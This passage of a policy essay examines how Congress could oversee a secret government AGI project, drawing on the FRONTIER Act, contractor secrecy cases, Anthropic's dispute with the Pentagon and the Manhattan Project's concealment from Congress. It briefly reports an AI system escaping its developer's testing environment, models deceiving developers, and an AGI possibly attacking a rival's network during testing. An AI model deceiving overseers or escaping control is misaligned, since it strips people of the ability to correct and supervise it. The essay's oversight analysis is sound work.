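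A government AGI project would probably escape nearly all of this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and covers models that someone makes available or uses in such commerce. A federal laboratory that kept its model on a sealed site could argue that it did neither. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenues and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a laboratory funded by appropriations may have no revenues. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who receives the reports, so the Senate would not vote on the appointment.

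The gap exists for a sensible reason, since Congress has other committees and laws for supervising the government's own programs. But those laws concern secrecy, spending and operations abroad. None of them requires officials to report that a model has deceived its developers or escaped their control, as the FRONTIER Act would require of a company. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, described an AI system's recent escape from its developer's testing environment as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". If the same thing happened in a classified federal laboratory, the bill would probably not require the laboratory to report it.

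The bill is not law. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond referral to two House committees. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing AI systems. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

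If the bill passed, it would apply differently to a company building AGI for the government than to a federal laboratory. The company's commercial revenue could bring it under the heavier duties, which extend to models it uses only internally. It would send its incident reports to the Commerce Department and could black out parts of its public reports on national security grounds. It could also claim that work under a classified contract was lawful federal activity and so fell outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

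## When private companies run secret programs

Aschenbrenner, the Commission, and Harris and Harris would all have companies build AGI. Contractors have done secret work for the US government since the 1940s, and outsiders have often struggled to find out what that work involved or to hold anyone responsible for the harm it caused. Several rules that let people examine and sue an agency apply only partly to its contractors.

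### Requests for records and lawsuits

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but it generally doesn't cover a company's own files. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a diabetes study that had received about $15 million in federal grants. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the government had never obtained the data, even though it had the right to.

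If a company does give a document to an agency, the agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), withholding such commercial information has not required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A Larkspur contractor could therefore keep its record of failed safety tests from the public even if no official had classified it.

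The government can obstruct lawsuits with the *state secrets privilege*, its power to keep evidence out of court, or end a case, because disclosure would harm national security. The privilege's modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948, a bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, killing nine men. Three of them were civilian engineers, whose widows sued. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report, which the justices had not read. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

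The government can also use the privilege to end a case against a company. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be interrogated under torture. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by 6 votes to 5. Much of the story was already public, but the majority thought that Jeppesen could not defend itself without risking the disclosure of real secrets. Judges have reason to be cautious because they can't undo a disclosure, but the dismissal left the men without a trial.

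### The A-12

The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft that the US Navy wanted for its carriers. In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop it. The contract had a target price of about $4.4 billion and a ceiling of $4.8 billion, and the first flight was planned for June 1990.

Because the A-12 was a special access program, few people outside it could read its cost reports and challenge the managers' estimates. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney finished a review of the Pentagon's main aircraft programs and told Congress that he would keep the A-12 but buy fewer. About five weeks later, the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be at least a year late and that costs would exceed the contract ceiling by more than they could absorb.

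That November, Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer who had led an inquiry, reported that the program's data had contained warning signs for months. A Pentagon analyst had forecast a large overrun before Cheney testified, but the forecast never reached him. Beach put much of the blame on pressure to report good news, which affects unclassified programs too. Special access made that pressure more dangerous because fewer people were in a position to notice the bad news themselves.

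Cheney cancelled the A-12 on January 7, 1991, saying that nobody could tell him its final cost. The Navy had paid the companies about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft.

The Navy declared the companies in default and demanded $1.35 billion back. The companies sued for about $1.2 billion, arguing that the government had caused the delays by withholding what it had learned about stealth from earlier secret aircraft. To test that claim, a court would have had to examine some of the country's most closely guarded technology, and the government invoked the privilege.

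After two decades of litigation, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that if secrecy prevents a court from judging a plausible defense, neither side can recover. The companies kept the $1.35 billion, the Navy did not have to pay the $1.2 billion, and the courts did not decide who was to blame. The dispute ended in 2014, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, agreed to provide about $400 million in aircraft and shipbuilding credit.

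An AGI contractor could raise the same defense by claiming that the government had withheld intelligence or test results the contractor needed. Congress therefore can't count on the courts to recover money that a secret project wastes.

### Who pays for the harm

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned in 1983 because the escape hatch of his crashed helicopter opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded his father $725,000 from the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to create a defense for military contractors. A company is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any danger that only the company knew about.

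The defense rests on the idea that a company should not pay for a design the government chose. But the government is usually immune from lawsuits over such choices too, which can leave the victim with nobody to sue. Companies may find the defense harder to use for AI, since nobody can write precise specifications for everything a trained model will do.

The government can also promise to pay a company's losses. Public Law 85-804, from 1958, allows such indemnities for unusually hazardous defense work. KBR, which the US Army hired in 2003 to restore Iraq's oil industry, had one in a part of its contract that was then classified. In 2012 a jury awarded $85 million to 12 Oregon National Guard soldiers who said that KBR had exposed them to a toxic chemical at a water plant. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the soldiers had sued in the wrong state. If the verdict had stood, KBR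 could have made taxpayers pay the damages under a clause they had not known about.

The CIA gave similar protection to the company of James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, the psychologists who designed its interrogation program after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to a later Senate study, the company received $81 million before the agency ended its contract in 2009, and contractors made up 85% of the detention and interrogation staff in 2008. The CIA also agreed to cover the company's legal costs. Two former prisoners and the family of a third, who had died in custody, sued the psychologists in 2015 and reached a confidential settlement in 2017, shortly before trial. The case got that far largely because the Senate had already published so much about the program. In 2022 the Supreme Court relied on the state secrets privilege to block another prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, from questioning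 the two men about a CIA site in Poland.

Governments indemnify companies that make explosives or handle plutonium because few would do the work if one accident could bankrupt them. An AGI developer would surely ask for the same protection. But an indemnified company has less to lose from carelessness, and the legislators who would have to fund a payout may not know it was promised.

### Hanford and Rocky Flats

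The US nuclear weapons complex is the closest precedent for the partnership Harris and Harris propose, because the government owned the plants and companies ran them.

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium under DuPont and then General Electric. Between 1944 and 1957 it released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it in the first few years. In December 1949 it deliberately released about 8,000 curies in one night, in an experiment that officials hoped would help them detect Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind learned the details in 1986, when public pressure led the Energy Department to release 19,000 pages of documents.

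Thousands of them sued the companies. In 2005 a jury awarded two of the first plaintiffs a little over $500,000 between them, and the last claims were settled in 2015, some 70 years after the largest releases. The government had indemnified DuPont and General Electric, so it paid the lawyers who fought the claims. The companies invoked the *Boyle* defense, but an appeals court rejected it because Congress had already written separate rules for nuclear accidents. A legislature can therefore override a contractor's immunity if it acts in advance.

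Rockwell International made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons at Rocky Flats, a federally owned plant near Denver. On June 6, 1989, dozens of agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. It maintained that the Energy Department had known how it handled waste and had wanted production to continue. Several grand jurors protested publicly that prosecutors had refused to charge any individuals, and a judge kept most of the grand jury's report sealed. In 2016 Rockwell and Dow Chemical, the plant's previous operator, settled with neighboring landowners for $375 million under a federal indemnity.

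Hiring a company did not add oversight at either plant, because the agency and the contractor both wanted plutonium and secrecy kept out the people who might have cared more about the iodine or the waste.

### Flexible agreements and contractor whistleblowers

Ordinary federal contracts must follow rules on competition, cost records and audits. Congress lets the Pentagon avoid most of these rules by using an *other transaction agreement*, which is meant to attract companies that don't normally work for the government. In 2003 the Army used one, worth about $15 billion, to give Boeing a leading role in Future Combat Systems, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors. Senator John McCain objected in 2005 that taxpayers lacked the usual protections against inflated prices, and the Army switched to an ordinary contract. The Pentagon still cancelled the program's main vehicles in 2009, after spending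 about $18 billion.

McCain could object because the agreement was public. In June 2025 the Pentagon used the same kind of agreement for a $200 million award to OpenAI, which it also announced. If it used one for a classified AGI project, only the few members of Congress with access could notice that the usual protections were missing.

Contractors' employees may notice problems first, but the law has protected them unevenly. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer for the company URS, warned in 2010 that a waste treatment plant under construction at Hanford might be unsafe. His managers took him off the project and moved him to a basement office, and URS later laid him off. He won a $4.1 million settlement in 2015. Tamosaitis could explain his concerns to a federal nuclear safety board and to reporters, which an engineer in a special access program could not lawfully do.

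Intelligence contractors had even less protection. Congress did not explicitly protect them from retaliation until January 2018. Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he leaked documents on mass surveillance in 2013, cited this gap as one reason for not using official channels. Officials correctly replied that a 1998 law already let contractors take urgent concerns to the intelligence committees, but that law did little for anyone whose employer then fired them.

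### When a contract binds more tightly than a statute

A government can sometimes discipline a company in ways it can't discipline itself. Prosecutors could charge Rockwell with crimes, but not the Energy Department. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who discovers that a contractor is cheating the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, but no such lawsuit exists against an agency. A company can also lose its contract. After security and financial scandals at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, the Energy Department decided in 2003 to invite rival bids for a contract that the University of California had held since 1943.

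Contracts can also set conditions for AI that no current statute imposes on an agency, such as outside testing before each training run, payment only after an audit, or an on-site inspector who can stop work. Companies that want classified work already have to satisfy security inspectors. Someone who trusts incentives more than officials' good intentions could reasonably prefer a well-written contract to a government laboratory.

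The agency holds these powers, so Congress benefits only if the agency uses them and reports what it finds. At Rocky Flats, the Energy Department had the contract, the inspectors and the money, but it took a criminal investigation to change how the plant operated.

The known cases are good evidence that each way of escaping control is real, but they can't show how often companies use it. They became public because of a crash, a cancelled aircraft, a raid, a lawsuit or a Senate investigation, so they overrepresent programs that failed or hurt people able to complain. Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft, which worked, entered service in 1983, five years before the Air Force acknowledged it. Other contractors may have done worse than Rockwell without anyone finding out.

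### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which handle secret and more sensitive information. A particular aim is to synthesize data faster, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026).

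WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reported that officials did not disclose what the agreements were worth, when the companies would start or which models would run first. Voters therefore know who the suppliers are but can't judge the price or the terms.

The government may not understand the AI it has bought, a problem that plutonium plants posed to a lesser degree. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's model Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that this opacity is common to AI models.

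The company can't see everything either. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the Pentagon used Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon and cloud providers tested each version before using it, by comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Once the model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. An oversight committee would therefore need to question both Anthropic, which knew how Claude had been trained, and the Pentagon, which knew what it was used for.

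### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had also granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide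 Claude without limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, while Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. Hegseth notified congressional committees, as the law required, but his letters did not describe what milder measures he had considered.

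Part of the Pentagon's case was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Contractors have a strong reason not to ask about classified uses if asking can help get a company labeled a risk.

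Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or similar subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", even with good motives |
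| Main finding | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions |
| Result | Set aside the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, 2–1 |

Lin found that Anthropic had no way to interfere with a deployed model. She also noted that the day after the designation, a Pentagon official had written of a new contract, "I think we are very close here." In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas answered that the Pentagon needs new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes through training. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that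 Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still under way in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's argument that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

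The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake.

### Who should judge how the military uses AI

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in court. It argues that a company may decline the military's business but can't expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once the military depends on it. Voters can remove a president but have no vote on Amodei's principles. A less principled company with better lawyers could also use its terms to protect its profits or a foreign customer. This argument becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful, because the sole supplier of an AGI system could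 dictate policy through its terms of service.

The opposing argument is that requiring use to be "lawful" offers little protection where Congress has not legislated. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic, told the appeals court that existing law does not adequately protect Americans from AI surveillance that uses the vast data agencies already hold. A company that knows how its model fails can also object before anyone is harmed, which a court or a later inquiry can't do.

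AFPI has the better principle, but it depends on voters being able to find out what their elected officials are doing. In a classified program they mostly can't, and government lawyers may decide in secret what is lawful. Relying on companies has practical problems. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon respected its limits, and it says that refusing to drop them cost it billions of dollars in lost business, over an agreement worth at most $200 million. Few companies could afford that, and eight others signed agreements within about two months of the designation.

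Congress could settle the question by passing a law that forbids the two uses or allows them under stated conditions. Elected representatives, rather than Hegseth or Amodei, would then decide what "any lawful use" covers. Legislators had an unusual opportunity to consider this in 2026 because the company and the Pentagon argued in public. In the deep version of Larkspur, a contractor that quit over the same issue could be prosecuted for explaining why.

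## How the Manhattan Project was kept from Congress

The Manhattan Project is the nearest precedent for the deep version of Larkspur. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans. Most of these workers, and most members of the Congress that funded the project, did not know what it was making. The managers' letters, diaries and budget memos are now public, so historians can trace who asked for money, what they told legislators and which questions they refused to answer.

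### How officials paid for it

President Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 because he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have "extremely powerful bombs" (Department of Energy, 2010). The first federal funding, $6,000, came in February 1940 (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). On October 9, 1941, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research, to move as fast as he could but to get permission before going into production. Vice President Henry Wallace attended that meeting and had known about the work since July (Atomic Archive). Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that even the vice president did not know. This is true of Harry Truman, who succeeded Wallace in January 1945, but not of Wallace.

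From late 1941, Wallace, Bush, Bush's deputy James Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, were responsible for broad policy, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. In mid-1942 Roosevelt approved full-scale production and brought in the Army Corps of Engineers. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, treats this as the decision that gave the United States a bomb by 1945. Roosevelt approved the project in stages, each more expensive than the last, without involving Congress. A legislature might sensibly control an AGI project through similar staged approvals.

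Vannevar Bush wanted to keep the Manhattan Project from Congress. In December 1942 he told Roosevelt that defending its budget before an appropriations committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy" (Wellerstein, 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). The early money came from funds that Roosevelt could spend at his discretion, and later money came from two Army budget lines, one for the Corps of Engineers and one called "Expediting Production". Wartime spending bills granted money in large sums with little detail, so even a member of Congress who read them closely would have learned nothing about a bomb.

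In that letter, Bush estimated the cost at $400 million, which he called "a serious figure". The final cost was about $2 billion, and no committee compared the two numbers while the work was going on. About 80% went to the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and only 4% to the laboratory at Los Alamos. Most of the money therefore paid for construction and engineering, which appropriators were used to examining. They could have asked whether the Army was overpaying for roads and housing without understanding nuclear fission.

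In an interview for The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein said that Congress was in a way a bigger threat to the Manhattan Project than Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union, because Congress could have shut it down. Foreign spies could not, and the Soviet spies did not want to interfere.

### What seven leaders learned in 1944

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave nobody information just because of their office, including members of Congress. This rule became hard to keep when the project's managers found they would need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*. President Roosevelt told Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties in Congress.

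On February 18, 1944, Stimson, Bush and Marshall met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson described the project's history, its cost so far and the amount needed to finish it. Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon would probably be, and Marshall explained how it might help win the war. The three legislators promised their full support and agreed to arrange the committee work so that nobody would find out what the money was for.

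In June, Stimson and Bush gave the same briefing to four senators: the majority and minority leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the military spending subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. They too promised to help, keep silent and prevent public discussion.

These briefings covered the weapon's purpose, cost and power, so the seven knew what they were supporting. But they were only seven of 531 members of Congress, and they learned of production some 20 months or more after Roosevelt had approved it. Through their promises, these congressional leaders also began helping the executive hide the project from their own members.

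House appropriators, not the three House leaders, examined the budget. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described what the appropriators were told in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). He and Marshall had mentioned the project "in a general way" in closed, off-the-record sessions. In February 1945 Patterson told a subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion and needed more money. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

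Much of this has been in history books for decades. When *The New York Times* presented the funding story as a discovery in January 2024, the Stanford historian Barton Bernstein replied that most of it was already well known and that the article contained errors, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024).

### The members who asked questions

According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the Senate voted unanimously in March 1941 to create a special committee on defense contracts. Truman, then a senator from Missouri, had proposed it and became its chairman. In 1943 its staff began asking about Hanford, an enormous plant near Pasco, Washington. Stimson telephoned Truman on June 17 and told him that the plant was part of a very important secret development. Truman answered, "that's all I want to hear", and called off the inquiry.

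Within a month Truman wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a former senator who had become a federal judge in Washington State, that the plant would produce "a terrific explosion for a secret weapon". The letter is good evidence for Bush's side of the argument, because a responsible senator had heard a little about the project and soon repeated it in writing. In March 1944 Truman tried again to have someone look into waste at Hanford. Stimson refused, and wrote in his diary that Truman was "a nuisance and a pretty untrustworthy man".

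Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan on the House subcommittee for military spending, was harder to put off. He had heard stories of waste and wanted to visit the sites, but Patterson talked him out of it around the beginning of 1944. A year later, the War Department needed permission to move more money into "Expediting Production". On February 24, 1945, Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Engel said he had a duty to find out what the money was for and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

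Patterson was asking Congress for money, but he told the three members that he did not know what the project was. He could only assure them that highly qualified people and capable companies were behind it.

Engel had leverage because he could object publicly when the subcommittee's report came to the House floor, which was due to happen the following Wednesday. Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel not to object on the floor, in return for a promise that he could visit some of the project's outer installations.

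In May 1945 Groves guided Engel, Taber and three other House appropriators (Clarence Cannon, George Mahon and Buell Snyder) around Oak Ridge for two days. They came back convinced that the money had been well spent and ready to support the next budget. No senators visited a site until after Japan surrendered.

Engel got inside the project because it had to keep asking Congress for money. The "no-year" funding that Harris and Harris want for an AGI project would weaken that kind of pressure. But Engel's success was limited, because he had asked about waste and got a tour led by the project's own managers, after most of the money had been spent.

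### How the reason for the bomb changed

Roosevelt began the project out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By May 1943 the officials supervising it were discussing the Japanese fleet as a first target. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed a secret memo agreeing that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against the Japanese. The Nuclear Museum says the memo confirmed Japan as the target, though its wording is more tentative. At the same meeting they rejected a proposal from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr for international control of nuclear weapons.

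That November, American investigators following the armies through Europe found German papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project because the original reason for it was gone, and agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945.

By then Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, was giving a different purpose, which was to win "the present war more quickly with a saving in American lives and treasure". This was a serious reason, and Congress might well have accepted it, because the war against Japan was still killing thousands of Americans a month. But the project did not have to persuade anyone outside it. Groves recalled in his memoirs that after Germany surrendered, Patterson asked him whether the surrender changed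 the plan to bomb Japan, and he said he saw no reason why it should.

In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war production from the White House, suggested to Roosevelt that a few independent scientists review the project. He warned that it had cost nearly $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Stimson persuaded Roosevelt that a review was unnecessary. Byrnes was worried about whether the bomb would work, so even his review might not have covered whether the country still needed it.

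### Who decided to use it

Truman, the senator whom Stimson had turned away a year earlier, became president on April 12, 1945, and gained final authority over the bomb. Thirteen days later Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told him that within four months the country would probably have a weapon that could destroy a city.

Stimson appointed an Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Atomic Archive lists its members as Bush, Conant, Byrnes, the physicist Karl Compton and senior officials from the Navy and State Departments. The physicists Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton served as scientific advisers. On June 1 the committee heard from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide. Byrnes had once been a senator, but no sitting legislator took part. The committee recommended using the bomb on Japan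 as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, later changed his mind and urged giving Japan a few days' notice.

Britain had a formal say in the bomb's use that Congress lacked. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each needed the other's consent to use the bomb against third parties, and the British gave theirs in July 1945. Even Truman's control was loose at first. The order of July 25 let the Air Force drop the first bomb after about August 3 and further ones as soon as they were ready. Truman did not require his express permission for another until August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki.

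The most organized dissent came from scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory. In June 1945 seven of them, led by James Franck, wrote a report that predicted a nuclear arms race and proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. Franck and Arthur Compton took the report to Washington. Stimson did not meet them, and they left it with an aide, along with a note from Compton criticizing its argument. A few days later the four scientific advisers reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and added that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military questions.

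Leo Szilard, whose warnings had helped start the project, had been trying to reach the president since March. *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 3/25/45* (Einstein, 1945) introduced Szilard to Roosevelt, but Einstein said in it that he did not know what Szilard wanted to say. Roosevelt died before they could meet, and Truman's staff sent Szilard to Byrnes. By Szilard's account, Byrnes asked how anyone could get Congress to fund atomic research after the war without showing results for the money already spent. If Szilard remembered correctly, having to answer to Congress after the war was a reason to use the bomb.

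In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition went through Army channels, and Groves's office held it until August 1. Truman, who was at the Potsdam conference, apparently never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

Four leading physicists considered the idea of a demonstration and rejected it on grounds that many historians find reasonable. But the dissenters could reach the president only through the people whose plan they opposed. They could not lawfully approach Rayburn, or even learn that he had heard of the bomb.

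### Did Congress consent?

A defender of the project can say that Congress consented in the only way a war allowed. It had declared war and voted huge sums that it expected the Army to spend in secret. Leaders of both parties learned about the project in 1944 and could have refused the money. After the war Congress punished nobody, and a Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% of Americans approved of the bombings. The government also disclosed the project quickly. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that it released a technical history days after the bombing of Nagasaki, saying that "the people of the country must be informed". By November Groves was testifying before the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945).

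The opposing view is that a few legislators approved money without knowing enough to judge. The seven had no scientist of their own to consult and heard only from the project's managers. The House subcommittee that approved the transfer in 1945 knew far less than the seven did. The historian Garry Wills goes further in *Bomb Power*, where he describes the project as "secretly funded at the behest of the President" and calls it a model for later covert government. In *Bomb Power and the Roots of Government Secrecy*, Aftergood (2010) finds Wills's thesis not always clear or consistent. There is better support for the narrower claim that later secret programs copied the project's hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

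Both sides are partly right because they are discussing different decisions. The seven leaders knowingly agreed to finish the bomb. No legislator agreed to start the project or to use the bomb on a city, and none reviewed the project's purpose after Germany was defeated. Public approval in August 1945 came after the bombs had exploded and the war was over, so it is weak evidence of consent to any of this and closer to what Mokrosinska calls vindication.

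The leaders' quick support in 1944 is also evidence against the idea that Roosevelt had to keep the project from them earlier. As far as historians know, all seven kept their promise. Bush could answer that a few trusted leaders are much safer than an appropriations committee, as Truman's letter showed, but that argument justifies briefing a few leaders in 1942 rather than none.

### How far the comparison with AGI holds

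| Point | Manhattan Project | Peacetime AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| War | A declared war that the public supported | No declared war; the threat is a forecast about China |
| Rival | Officials feared a German bomb program that barely existed | Officials might misjudge China's aims in the same way |
| Public knowledge | Few people had heard that an atomic bomb was possible | Companies openly say they want to build AGI |
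| Ownership | The government owned the plants and the product | Companies own most of the chips, models and expertise |
| Commercial use | None during the war | The same systems sell to businesses and consumers |
| Cost | Less than 1% of US war spending | Perhaps trillions, by Aschenbrenner's estimate |
| Expertise | Nearly all in the project or under its control | Spread over many companies and countries |
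| Decision to use | A separate step after the bomb existed | Possibly none, if the AI starts work while in development |

The war is the difference that matters most for consent. Members of Congress let Stimson turn them away because they trusted him in an emergency that everyone could see. A president who asked for the same trust in peacetime would first have to convince Congress that there was an emergency, which would mean telling it something about AI.

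Commercial use also weakens the comparison. Gibbons cites two experts who argue that releasing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve has no counterpart in nuclear weapons. An AGI project could therefore affect the public, perhaps through an ordinary-looking product, long before officials formally decided to use it.

The last row of the table matters most for a legislature. In 1945, officials had three weeks between the first nuclear test and the bombing of Hiroshima when they could at least have consulted Congress. Developers of an AGI might use it to write its successor or attack a rival's network while still testing it, which would leave no time to consult Congress between test and use.

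The strongest resemblance between the Manhattan Project and a secret AGI project is in how insiders behave. Manhattan Project insiders had spent a great deal on a project few people knew about, which gave them reasons to finish it and show results whether or not the original threat remained. Those reasons weren't specific to physics or war, so an AGI project that began as insurance against China would face the same pressure.

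### What one success can prove

During the Manhattan Project, the US executive built a decisive weapon at enormous cost while most of Congress knew nothing about it. We can't conclude that the project succeeded because it was kept from Congress, since no similar program ran in the open at the same time. As *Nuclear Secrecy* points out, no other country in that war moved from research to full production. With the same money, industrial capacity and physicists who had fled Europe, the project might have produced a bomb just as fast if forty appropriators had known about it.

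The project's reputation is also partly due to timing. If the bomb had failed its test or the war had ended in June, the investigation that Byrnes feared would probably have followed. People would now cite the project as the leading example of what happens when officials spend $2 billion without supervision, even though its relations with Congress would have been almost the same.

Even the project's success was more limited than people who call for a new Manhattan Project usually suppose. Wellerstein argues that haste and secrecy left the government without a coherent postwar policy on atomic energy, and with a false belief that a single "secret" would preserve its monopoly. Spies had already told Stalin a great deal. Wellerstein would accept another such project only against a danger comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. The officials who believed in that danger in 1942 were wrong, although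 they were sincere and well informed by the standards of the time.

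## Secret nuclear programs in Britain, France, Israel and Sweden

Peacetime nuclear programs are a better guide than the Manhattan Project to how a government might treat its legislature during an AGI project, because the Manhattan Project's managers could cite a world war to justify secrecy. Four democracies ran peacetime programs in the decades after 1945. Britain and France built bombs, and Israel almost certainly did too, though its government has never said so. Sweden publicly debated whether to build a bomb, did some of the work quietly and then gave up.

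### Britain's decision of 1947

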